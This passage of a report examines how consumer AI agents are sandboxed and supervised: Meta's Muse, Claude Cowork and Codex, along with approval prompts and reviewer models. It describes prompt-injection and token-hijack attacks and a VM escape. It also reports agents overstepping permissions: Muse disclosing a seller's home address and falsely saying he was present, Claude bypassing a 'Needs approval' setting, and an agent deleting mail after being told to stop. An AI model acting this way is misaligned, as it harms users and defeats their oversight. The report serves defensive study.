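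Anthropic says that this had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still confines the code the agent runs. That is right for code, but file access now depends on Anthropic's own permission checks instead of the hypervisor, and Anthropic warns in the same article that the components it built itself have been the weakest part of its defences. As an example of how such a check can fail, it describes a folder that contains a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. If the app approves the path before following the link, the agent can end up outside the folder the user selected.

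Local add-ons are a larger exception. Anthropic treats them like any other software the user installs, so the virtual machine does not confine a malicious add-on.

Isolation also makes the agent harder to monitor. The software companies use to detect suspicious activity on employees' computers cannot inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

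### On a separate machine in the cloud

Muse can run entirely in Meta's cloud, without using the user's computer. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes a Linux virtual machine for each user, with a browser and enough storage and processing power for the agent to write and run its own programs. The phone apps and the website connect directly to this machine. A mistaken command there can destroy work on the cloud machine, but not the photos on the user's laptop.

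Meta designed the machine assuming that an attacker may already be influencing the agent. It divided the machine into two parts, and the agent works in the one Meta calls the runtime cell, with the user's workspace and the tools it runs. The cell is a container with its own file system, but it shares the virtual machine's kernel. Even a program with full administrator rights in the cell counts as an ordinary user outside it. The cell also blocks some requests to the kernel, and programs in it lack the rights to reconfigure the network or inspect other programs through the kernel's debugging functions.

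Outside the cell, Meta runs the services that the agent must not be able to change. They include classifiers for prompt injection, a store for the user's credentials, and Sentinel, which checks everything leaving the machine. Muse's requests to connected services leave the cell without the real token. Sentinel adds the token at the network boundary, as Columbus (2026) explains in *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility*.

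The design is careful, and Meta published it in unusual detail. The machine is virtual and runs on servers that Meta operates, so the phrase "your own dedicated computer" can mislead. Sheasha also states that Muse sends data out of the machine for inference, the computation that produces the model's output, which can include the text of an email the model has to read. The virtual machine separates users from one another and the agent from its credentials, but not users from Meta.

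OpenAI gives each dot a separate computer, which it calls a protected workspace. This keeps the files and programs of a dot that handles travel separate from those of a dot that handles taxes. If both dots are connected to the same mailbox, however, information could still pass between them through it.

The cloud version of Codex deletes the user's stored secrets before the agent starts, so an attacker who takes over the agent can't steal or use them. Programs can use the secrets and the network during an earlier setup phase, but the agent itself has no internet access by default. A mail agent can't work this way because it needs access to the mailbox while it works.

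### Two holes in Muse's boundaries

A virtual machine is only as strong as the software that enforces it. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta's engineers found several flaws in the weeks before Muse came out, some in the Linux virtualization software underneath it. At least one could have let an ordinary Muse user break out of the virtual machine and read sensitive internal Meta databases. Koebler relied on internal documents and posts and an anonymous source at Meta.

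Anyone who signs up for Muse gets a virtual machine on Meta's servers and an agent that will run programs on it. The hypervisor normally confines those programs to the virtual machine. If they escape, they can interact with the host server and possibly with other customers' machines, and an attacker can then try to reach whatever the server can reach. Cloud companies have rented out virtual machines for years and face the same problem, but an executive's post quoted by Koebler called running agents for the public "a fundamentally different paradigm" for Meta.

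One of the flaws was related to a 16-year-old bug in Linux that researchers had found in July. Anthropic says that the hypervisors in its products have been dependable and that the parts it built itself have failed. Meta's experience does not refute this, but it shows that software can still have flaws after years of use.

Meta's teams began an urgent hardening effort on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch. Besides fixing the flaws, they reduced the number of services agents could reach and restricted the network addresses and ports available to the agents' host servers. Those restrictions may matter more in the long run than any single fix, because they limit what an attacker gains from the next escape. Meta now offers up to $300,000 to anyone who reports a way from Muse into its production systems.

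The other flaw was on the user's computer. On 17 September, Meta released a Mac app that can read local files, messages, notes and the calendar with permission. Four days later Patrick Wardle, a Mac security researcher, disclosed that malware could use the app to take over the agent. Columbus reports that the app had an undocumented setting that determined where it sent the user's dictation for transcription. Without special permission from macOS, any program running under the user's account could change that setting and capture the token that controlled Muse. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) adds that malware could inject instructions.

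Wardle showed what the token made possible. Through a hijacked Muse session, he obtained the location of a linked iPhone in Barcelona and started a scan for nearby Bluetooth devices from the phone. Malware on a Mac could not normally do that to a phone in another place, but Muse could because its owner had connected the two.

Meta removed the setting from the public version of the app within a day, and Wardle confirmed that the fix worked. David Singleton of Meta described the flaw as a local privilege escalation, meaning that an attacker already needed to be running a program on the Mac. That is accurate, and it makes the flaw less serious than one that can be exploited from anywhere on the internet. But Wardle pointed out that attackers can get a program running by persuading someone to paste a command into their computer, a common trick.

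The runtime cell and the credential store protect the user's credentials from a hijacked agent. Wardle did not need to defeat either of them, because someone with the control token can pose as the user and give the agent orders without having the credentials. Every device that can control the agent is therefore part of its security boundary, including an old laptop that the user rarely updates.

### What an intact boundary lets through

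An agent can also leak data without escaping its isolation. Anthropic describes a case that an outside researcher reported in Cowork. The virtual machine could send traffic only to approved addresses, including Anthropic's own API, which the product needs to function. The researcher placed a file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and a key to another Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The filter allowed the upload because the address was approved.

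Anthropic fixed this by adding a check inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying that session's own token. It also now treats approving an address as permitting everything anyone can do there, which on many sites includes uploading files to a stranger's account.

A developer, Peter James, found how much data an agent can send out through a permitted route. In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem* (James, 2026), he describes asking Muse to archive every file it could see and send the archive to his Google Drive. The archive was 6.8 GB when unpacked and contained system files, Muse's internal manuals and memory files, records of 113 helper agents, and some files with SSH keys, which programs use to log in to other computers.

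James was the user and had asked for the export, so this was not an attack. He did not demonstrate an escape from the container or establish whether the keys worked. The contents still matter because an agent accumulates memory over months of use. If it is hijacked, it can expose more than the email it is processing, including logs that may describe tasks the user has long forgotten.

Suppose the machine has no bugs, shares nothing with other customers and never exposes a credential to the agent. The user asks the agent to pay the plumber's invoice, and it comes across the stranger's email asking for the bank statements. If the model follows that instruction, it writes two calls to Gmail, one to find the statements and one to send them to the stranger. The machine has to allow calls to Gmail, or the agent could not handle mail at all. The boundary adds the real token, as designed, and Gmail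 delivers the statements to the stranger without anyone having broken into or out of the machine.

A sealed machine protects what is outside it from programs inside it, but the user has deliberately given the agent access to a mailbox outside the machine. Keeping the access token in a separate store prevents an attacker from copying it and logging in later, but the agent can still use the token on the attacker's behalf. Isolation can remove most of the danger for a coding agent, whose valuable material may all be in one folder. It removes less of the danger for consumer agents because they do much of their work in other companies' services.

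### Separating the parts of an agent

One response is to isolate risky tasks within the agent. James found that Muse processes video files in a small, separate sandbox with no network access and only an input and an output folder. Video software is complicated, and a malicious file might take control of it. In that sandbox, the compromised software would have access to little besides the video and no way to send anything out. Meta apparently took the sandboxing tool from a copy of OpenAI's Codex that it ships with Muse and does not otherwise use.

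Add-ons are harder to separate, because they normally all feed text to the same model. *IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2025) proposes running each third-party app in its own compartment, with its own copy of the model and its own memory. A trusted central program, the hub, receives the user's request and selects the app to handle it. The apps cannot communicate directly. If one needs something from another, it sends a request in a fixed format through the hub, which asks the user for permission.

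In the plumber's invoice example, the add-on that reads PDFs would receive only one file. Its description might still contain the instruction to pass along every attachment "for better accuracy", but the model reading that description would have no access to the mailbox. It would have to request the attachments through the hub, and the user would see an odd request from a PDF reader. In one of the paper's test attacks, text from one ride-hailing app altered the fares that the agent reported for a competitor. When the apps run in separate compartments, that text never reaches the model that handles the competitor's app.

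The extra work added less than 30 percent to the running time for three-quarters of the queries tested, which seems modest. But the protection doesn't extend inside each compartment. A mail app must read strangers' messages and may also need to send replies, so a stranger's email and the ability to send are already in the same compartment.

For browser agents, it makes sense to set permissions by website and action. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) is designed for agents that work through clicks. It checks the requests that the browser sends to the website, rather than the clicks themselves. A map of the site translates these requests into meaningful actions, such as reading or sending a message. The website supplies rules about these actions, and a model selects and adapts those that fit the user's task. A browser extension then blocks any request the rules don't allow.

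This would considerably narrow what an agent can do in a logged-in browser. An agent asked to find an invoice could open messages in Gmail but not send any. The protection depends on someone mapping each site accurately and updating the map when the site changes, and on the model choosing the right rules. If the user asks the agent to find the invoice and forward it to an accountant, the rules have to permit sending and specify which message may go to which address, but the user may not have given the accountant's address.

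## Asking the user: approval prompts, settings and written rules

Suppose a user asks an agent to forward an invoice to their accountant, and the agent finds two accountants in the contacts. No rule written in advance can determine which one the user meant, but the agent can ask. An approval prompt is a request to allow or refuse a specific action before the agent takes it. It protects the user only if they read it and can tell from it what the agent is about to do.

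### What a prompt has to show

"Allow the agent to use Gmail?" gives the user almost nothing to judge. For the plumber's invoice, an informative prompt would show:

- the action: a payment, rather than "continue" or the technical name of a tool;
- the recipient: the plumber's name and account number;
- the data or amount: $240, or for a message, the full text and any attachments;
- the consequence: the money leaves today, and the bank may be unable to get it back.

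The program around the model should take the first three from the tool call itself. If the model writes the description, a stranger's email can influence the wording, and the user may approve "pay the plumber" when the call would send the money to someone else's account. Even with an accurate prompt, the user may still approve the fake invoice, because few people know their plumber's account number. A line such as "you have never paid this account before" would help more than the number alone.

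Products usually let the user allow an action once, always or never. Choosing "always" creates a standing rule, and its scope depends on what the product stores. The rule might cover payments to this payee, any payment up to $240 or every use of the payment tool, and the button can look the same in each case.

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides for people who build agents, says an approval should cover one exact effect in one exact state, and never a goal. Approving "sort out the plumber" would not approve every reasonable way of doing it. The slides also advise rechecking the conditions just before the action and keeping a receipt afterwards. If the user approves a $240 payment and the plumber sends a corrected bill for $190 before the agent pays, the old approval no longer applies and the agent should ask again.

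According to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026), Meta says each purchase made with Muse needs its own approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method.

### A walkthrough of five commercial agents

A product may give users less control than its settings page describes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested this on five agents from two companies: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots with connectors, the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex, and ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a remote browser.

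The two researchers, both at the University of Washington, did the main tests in late May and early June 2026. They set up each agent in a clean environment with a new account and looked through the menus for permission settings. They granted a few permissions, such as access to a Gmail account created for the experiment or to a folder on the computer, and gave the agent a task that needed them. They repeated the task under every available setting, using a new session each time. Finally, they revoked the permissions and checked whether the agent could still do the task.

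ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or approve anything in advance. Agent mode had no permission settings for its remote browser and did not let the user approve or deny actions there. ChatGPT therefore opened Gmail and did other things in that browser without asking, though the same actions needed permission in chat mode. A user tired of the prompts in chat mode could avoid them all by switching to agent mode.

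The Claude chatbot let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected for that action. The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the call as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but the log entry is stronger, and the researchers got the same result on at least three occasions in June and July.

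The draft did no harm, since the researchers had asked for an email, but the label was a problem. Michael and Roesner conclude that a reviewer model, a second AI model that decides whether an action may proceed, sometimes decided in the user's place without notifying them. Users could not turn it off, and their only stricter option was to block the tool. Codex also had a reviewer model, but it was a visible setting that was off by default. The setting applied to every tool in the session, so users could not let the reviewer decide on file edits while making decisions about the network themselves.

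Once a user had let Claude Cowork read or delete files in a folder, they could not revoke that access for the session within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but old sessions kept it when the user reopened them from the history. If someone let Cowork delete files in a receipts folder in June and reopened that session in September, Cowork could still delete files there. As far as the researchers could tell, the only permanent remedies were to use the operating system's own controls, where available, or to uninstall the app.

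Some of this is out of date. OpenAI has replaced agent mode with ChatGPT Work, and users of its Chrome extension can now list the websites ChatGPT may use. Michael and Roesner reported Claude's behaviour to Anthropic on 2 July. They mention no fix or later test in their paper, although it cites news articles from as late as September, so the findings on Claude and Cowork describe the products as they were in early summer.

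### The Marketplace sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, wanted to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse deal with the buyers. "I kind of went into it like a guinea pig," Robb said (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*). Citing Business Insider, Arntz (2026) reports in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* that Robb had entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies.

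Robb said Muse then accepted a very low price, gave a buyer his home address and agreed on a pickup, all without asking or telling him.

Europa Press' *La IA Muse de Meta dio la dirección de un usuario* (2026) gives a timeline of the buyer's evening. He reached Robb's building at about 21:15 and sent several messages. At 21:27 Muse replied from Robb's account that Robb was there, although he was not available. The buyer gave up at 21:38 and left Robb a bad rating. The timeline comes from screenshots Robb posted of Muse's explanation to him, not from an interview with the buyer. In that explanation, Muse said the 21:27 reply was its fault. According to Sataua, Robb and the buyer later made amends.

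David Singleton of Meta wrote on X that he had contacted Robb to find out what had happened. He added that whenever Meta had investigated similar reports with users, it had found that Muse was following direct instructions and had asked for permission correctly. Robb answered that Muse had asked him nothing until the buyer turned up. Singleton's remark about earlier cases did not establish what Muse had done in this one. Sood (2026) wrote at the time, in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, that it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used authorisation it already had.

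Both men could be right. Muse may well have asked Robb whether it could reply to buyers, and Robb may well have said yes without expecting a stranger at his door that night. With a pickup address filled in and permission to reply, a program could reasonably infer that it should give the address to a buyer who has agreed on a price. More generally, Arntz says an agent may treat permission to reply as permission to disclose sensitive information or commit the user to a meeting.

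Permission to reply covers a whole class of future messages, whereas consent to a disclosure concerns a particular recipient, piece of information and time. Robb could not have given that consent on the setup screen, because there was no buyer, price or appointment yet. A later prompt could have read, "Accept this buyer's offer and send him your home address, for pickup at 21:15 tonight?" Robb could have seen from that prompt that the price was too low and that he would not be there.

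According to Europa Press, Muse launched with a prompt of this kind for purchases, a confirmation step before checkout. Muse would therefore have had to ask Robb before buying him a $10 cable, but by his account it could accept a low price for his keyboard and tell a stranger where he lived without asking.

Many other failures have the same form. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 cases of failure between people and agents, and puts 261 of them under "boundary violation", where the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. In some, the agent treated a request for information as a reason to act. In others, users could not tell what the agent could access on their behalf. Because the collection contains only failures, it cannot show how often agents overstep in everyday use, but it does suggest that Robb's misunderstanding was ordinary.

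### Approval fatigue

One well-placed question would probably have spared Robb the visit. But if agents ask about everything, people see prompts all day and stop reading them. This approval fatigue also occurs with cookie banners and browser security warnings. tianpan.co (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users of Claude Code approve 93 percent of permission prompts.

Most prompts in a coding session concern things the programmer wants done, so even a careful person would approve most of them, and that figure does not prove carelessness. A better test is whether people refuse the few prompts they should, which requires knowing which those are.

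*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment from August 2026 in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. The agent, which was not under attack, proposed 18 actions. The user's stated goals required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading recent bank transactions to help with the travel budget.

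One group of 34 people had to approve or refuse every action. They approved 94 percent of the required actions and 40 percent of the unrequested ones, so the prompts helped but did not stop all the overreach. Approval also varied widely by action. Thirty of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Twelve let it read private messages, and twelve let it permanently delete an old timesheet.

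Some of these approvals may have been sensible, because any action outside the assigned task counted as overreach, and a person might welcome a call to the airport that they hadn't thought to request. It is harder to see why a third of participants would want their private messages read when the trip didn't require it.

The group spent an average of 142 seconds on its decisions, or about eight seconds per prompt. An agent that asked 18 times a day would ask more than 6,500 times a year. The session took about 11 minutes, so it shows how people answer prompts that are new to them. People who have used an agent for months may do worse.

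In a second group of 44 people, a reviewer model had already approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven cases of overreach. These participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt but approved 46 percent of the overreach, slightly more than the first group. If the number of prompts were the main problem, they should have approved less. Fatigue may take longer than 11 minutes to matter, or people may approve actions for other reasons, such as the agent's suggestion sounding helpful.

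### Predicting the user's answer

A system can ask users for permission less often by predicting their answers. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, argue that the two permission systems familiar from phones don't suit agents. Asking at installation fails because an agent's needs change with each request. Asking during use works when an app needs only a few things, such as the location or the camera, but an agent may need many pieces of personal data for a single request.

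In one study, 205 people imagined training a futuristic personal assistant and decided what data it could share in a range of situations, including health, finance and entertainment. Individuals tended to be consistent within a given kind of situation, and their answers often resembled other participants' answers, which makes it possible to predict such decisions.

The resulting permission assistant combines two methods. A language model receives some of the user's earlier decisions as examples and infers the answer to a new request. Collaborative filtering, which is also used to recommend films, finds people who have decided similarly in the past and uses their choices. The combination predicted participants' decisions correctly 85.1 percent of the time. With no history from the user, accuracy was 66.9 percent, and decisions from one to four earlier queries improved it by 10.8 percent. When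 the assistant answered only where it was confident, accuracy reached 94.4 percent, but some requests remained undecided.

At 85.1 percent accuracy, an agent would get roughly one in seven of these decisions wrong, or about three a day if it made 20. Wrongly sharing information is worse than wrongly withholding it, because a disclosure is usually permanent, while a refusal only causes an extra question or a delay. A sensible product would therefore require more confidence before sharing a passport number than a favourite cuisine, and ask the user about the remaining cases.

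A prediction from past choices can also reflect someone's general preferences correctly but still be wrong in a particular case. Robb might have given his address to couriers and buyers many times before, and an assistant trained on those decisions might have predicted that he would agree again. He may have been generally willing to share his address for a pickup, but his past decisions would not have shown whether he was at home. The study also covered only data sharing, so its results do not extend to purchases or deletions. Participants answered hypothetical questions, and their answers may not match what they would do with their own records.

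### Comparing designs on simulated users

Each of these designs saves the user some effort and takes away some control, so comparing them requires running them on the same tasks. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes software with one part that runs an agent with interchangeable permission designs and another that tests it automatically. The study compared six designs in three scenarios, using three synthetic responders, which are programs that stand in for users with different habits.

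Brigham and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a mailbox and receives a request to forward the details of a family reunion. The sender might be a cousin or a stranger, and often only the user knows which. They found that user input could considerably strengthen privacy and security because users have this kind of knowledge. They also found that help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding, that designs have to allow for users who get tired of prompts, and that no design was best in every situation.

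Researchers can have simulated users repeat exactly the same day under each design, which people can't do. But a simulated user tires in whatever way the programmer chose, so the results on fatigue can only be as good as that choice. Yan draws a more specific lesson from Janus, in which one assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. The tests showed that a rule that suited the first case might not fit a later one. If a user lets the agent send the reunion details to one cousin, and that decision becomes a rule allowing it to send them to "family", the rule would also cover anyone who convincingly claims to be a relative.

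### Rules the user writes

Users can also write rules in advance, in their own words. OpenAI's dots have a feature for this called Custom Rules, where a user might write "never share my address" or "ask me before you accept an offer".

How well such a rule protects the user depends on whether ordinary code enforces it or it is only an instruction in the model's prompt. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent still started deleting messages from her real inbox, and it continued after she told it to stop.

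Code that enforces a rule must recognise which calls the rule covers. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and its tools. A language model reads each tool's name and description and labels what the tool can do, such as spend, send or delete, and the program applies the user's rule for that label. On 100 previously unseen tools, the model's main label matched human judgments 90 percent of the time and its full set of labels 69 percent. When Yan simulated a user who had forbidden a whole category of action, the program failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped and blocked 4 percent of those it should have allowed. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced misses to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7 percent.

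Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own. Yan's tests did not include tools with deliberately misleading descriptions, which would presumably have made the results worse.

For the experiment, Yan fixed the labels by hand so that such mistakes could not affect the outcome. The third group of 35 people set one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and then supervised the same day as the others.

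| | User approves every action | Reviewer model handles some | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |

People who had written their own rules let the most overreach through. After adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less of it than people who approved every action. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the reviewer-model group, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. The rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time over one day, though the setup time would matter less over a longer period.

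The main reason is that most of the rules only triggered a prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. When the prompts came, they approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they saw. Only 15 unrequested actions went ahead automatically under an "allow" rule.

The missed opportunity was clearest with private information. None of the day's tasks required it, so "never" would have blocked all the overreach in that category without hindering any task. Ten people chose "never", but 23 chose "ask", and most of those then let the agent read the user's bank transactions and private messages. They could not have known in advance that the agent could do its tasks without this information. In the other three categories, a fixed rule would have been awkward, because "spend money" covered both the airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass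 they had not.

Why this group approved more at the prompts is less clear. Selection could explain part of the difference, since people who had chosen "never" did not see those prompts and the more permissive ones remained. But it cannot explain all of it. For $12 of travel insurance, 19 of the 35 people in the group approved at a prompt. That is 54 percent, even counting those who saw no prompt, compared with 35 percent in the group asked to approve every action. Perhaps participants who had set rules felt that they had already dealt with the risk, or took a prompt as a sign that the action was within their rules. Yan's experiment cannot show whether either explanation is right. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much overreach they had stopped.

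The result comes from one simulated day with no real money or messages at stake. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap to the first group was larger, at 25 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. More precise rules might work better than four broad categories.

Yan suggests several improvements. Before a user picks "ask", the product could show examples of actions that will trigger prompts and estimate how many to expect. It could also learn narrower rules from repeated answers, such as offering to allow messages to one person after the user has approved several, while still asking about new recipients. For actions that the user can reverse, a short countdown could replace the question, with time to cancel before the action runs or undo it afterwards. A countdown would suit archiving a newsletter,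 but it would not have helped Robb unless he had been looking at his phone, because nobody could take the address back once the buyer had it.

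## A second model that checks each action

Vendors have begun to let a reviewer model answer approval prompts so that users see fewer of them. When the agent proposes a tool call, the program running the agent pauses the call. The reviewer receives the call, some of the conversation and a written policy, and it allows the call, refuses it or passes the decision to the user. It can judge the same action differently depending on what the user requested. For example, a payment to the plumber makes sense if the user said "pay the plumber's invoice", but not if the user said "find the plumber's invoice".

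Many actions never reach the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that in this mode, file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review because they change nothing or the user can undo them. Codex's auto-review checks only requests that would otherwise need the user's approval, mostly for actions outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of the seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three, compared with 720 prompts under manual approval.

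### What the reviewer may read

A reviewer needs context to judge an action, but that context may include text from an attacker. Anthropic's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the tools' output, where a stranger's email would appear. It also doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a claim such as "the user implicitly approved this earlier" might lead it to approve the action.

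With the email that asks for the user's bank statements, the reviewer would see a request to pay a plumber, followed by a call that sends bank statements to an unknown address. It could refuse the call without knowing about the email, because nothing the user wrote justifies sending the statements. The fake invoice is harder to catch because the reviewer would see a request to pay an invoice and a payment of $240, with no way to tell whether the account number came from the plumber or a stranger. Anthropic acknowledges this kind of blind spot and accepts it to keep hostile text away from the reviewer.

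By contrast, OpenAI's Codex reviewer sees a shortened transcript that includes relevant tool outputs but not the agent's hidden reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It can also look things up without changing anything. A reviewer like this could compare the account number with earlier invoices, but the stranger's email might then influence it too. The coding tool Cursor also lets its reviewer open files, because it can't tell what a script does from a command such as "python script.py".

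When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tool results to what its reviewer saw, the reviewer got worse at catching overreach. When the reviewer saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for. Anthropic runs a separate scan on tool results before the agent reads them. If the text looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the scan adds a warning but still passes the text on.

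An agent can give the reviewer more context without showing it text written by strangers. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for unsaved work and tells the reviewer what it found. Before a payment, a mail agent could similarly use ordinary code to tell the reviewer whether the user has paid that account before.

Helper agents make it harder to tell what the user asked for. When the main agent delegates a task, its instruction replaces the user's message in the helper's conversation, so everything the helper does can look authorised. Anthropic's system therefore reviews the task before the main agent hands it over. It also reviews the helper's actions when the helper finishes, in case something the helper read has hijacked it.

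### Refusals, overrides and doubt

After a refusal, both Codex and Claude Code tell the agent to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. They also limit repeated attempts, because an agent could otherwise keep varying an action until one version was approved. Codex stops after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code returns to ordinary prompts after three in a row or 20 in a session.

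Users can overrule some refusals. In Codex, they can approve a refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users can approve a blocked action in the conversation if they name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. By that standard, "you can email the statements" would probably be too vague, because it doesn't name a recipient. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that the reviewer should never approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. For these, users must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

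The reviewer also considers restrictions stated in the conversation, such as "wait until I review this". This helps enforce instructions like "confirm before acting", which the agent in Yan's example ignored. But the reviewer has to find the restriction in the conversation each time, so it may be lost if Claude Code condenses a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

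Claude Code's reviewer checks an action in up to two steps. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks the action, it then reasons about it before making a final decision. In Anthropic's tests, the second step reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5 percent to 0.4 percent. It also allowed some dangerous actions that the first step had blocked, which raised the share of overreach missed from 6.6 to 17 percent and the share of data theft missed from 1.8 to 5.7 percent. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, but a consumer product could reasonably choose the opposite for bank transfers.

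When the reviewer fails to return a verdict at all, Claude Code denies the action.

### The checks in Muse and dots

Muse's Sentinel, which checks everything that leaves the user's cloud machine, seems closer to a set of rules than to a reviewer model. According to SiliconANGLE, it looks for an existing policy that authorises the action and, if it can't find one, asks the user. Sheasha writes that separate models also inspect the inputs and outputs of Muse's main model.

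How well a check like Sentinel works depends on how broad its policies are. If it treated Robb's approval of automatic replies as covering every message to a buyer, it would have let Muse send his address without asking. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta recommends human confirmation before irreversible actions when people use its newer Muse Wonder models. Under that advice, Muse would have needed Robb's confirmation before sending his address.

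OpenAI says that a separate check runs before dots act, in addition to the Custom Rules that users write. Codex auto-review is the best guide to how OpenAI builds such checks, although the check in dots may work differently. OpenAI also uses auto-review, along with sandboxing, agent identities and monitoring, for persistent agents like OpenClaw that it runs internally.

### Published error rates

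The published error rates come from coding agents. A reviewing model can allow a harmful action or block a harmless one, and most tests measure only one of these errors. The table combines figures from Anthropic, from Trębacz and colleagues, and from besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, which summarises an outside stress test.

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
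|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | – | 0.4% |
| | 52 real cases of overreach | 17% | – |
| | 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | 5.7% | – |
| | 1,053 dangerous commands, also shown to human testers | 11% | – |
| | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, before and after improvements | 12%, then 7% | – |
| | Outside stress test, all 253 actions | 81.0% | 19.8% |
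| | The same test, only the 160 actions subject to review | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex auto-review | Real requests that users had approved | – | 0.9% |
| | Synthetic overreach | 9.7% | – |
| | Synthetic prompt injection: running code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 0.7% | – |
| | Synthetic prompt injection, including deletion and tampering | 9.8% | – |
| | MonitoringBench (hard), where one refusal per session counts as a catch | 3.9% | – |

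Both reviewers missed more overreach than data theft. Anthropic found that in most of its reviewer's misses, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer would treat this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

The 17 percent figure rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Trębacz and colleagues add that many of the deletion and tampering cases that auto-review allowed were not serious, and that researchers often agreed with its decision.

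The stress test produced much worse results, but its tasks were deliberately ambiguous, so the 81 percent figure is not an estimate for everyday use. Of the 115 excessive actions that went ahead, 51 were of kinds that Claude Code exempts from review, so a better reviewer would not have stopped them.

### What the rates mean over 10,000 actions

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and its reviewer catches 90 percent of harmful actions and wrongly stops 1 percent of harmless ones. The reviewer catches nine harmful actions, misses one, and stops about 100 harmless ones. If every stopped action goes to the user for approval, someone whose agent takes 100 actions a day gets about one needless prompt a day, and the reviewer misses one harmful action every 100 days.

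The user would see about 109 prompts instead of 10,000, and roughly one in 12 would concern something harmful. But the user might still approve some of the nine harmful actions the reviewer caught. At the 46 percent approval rate Yan found for people helped by a reviewer model, about four would go ahead. Together with the one the reviewer missed, that makes five of the original ten. A reviewer that refuses outright avoids this problem, but each mistaken refusal forces the agent to find another way or give up.

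### Whether a reviewer does better than the user

Anthropic has the most direct evidence for reviewers. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. In 800 cases, auto mode blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six, the tester refused a command that auto mode had allowed.

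The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands over time. They refused about 17 percent early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Yan's sessions were too short to show such a decline. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone looking after their own bank account. Yan's participants, who judged actions described in everyday terms, refused a far larger share of the overreaching actions.

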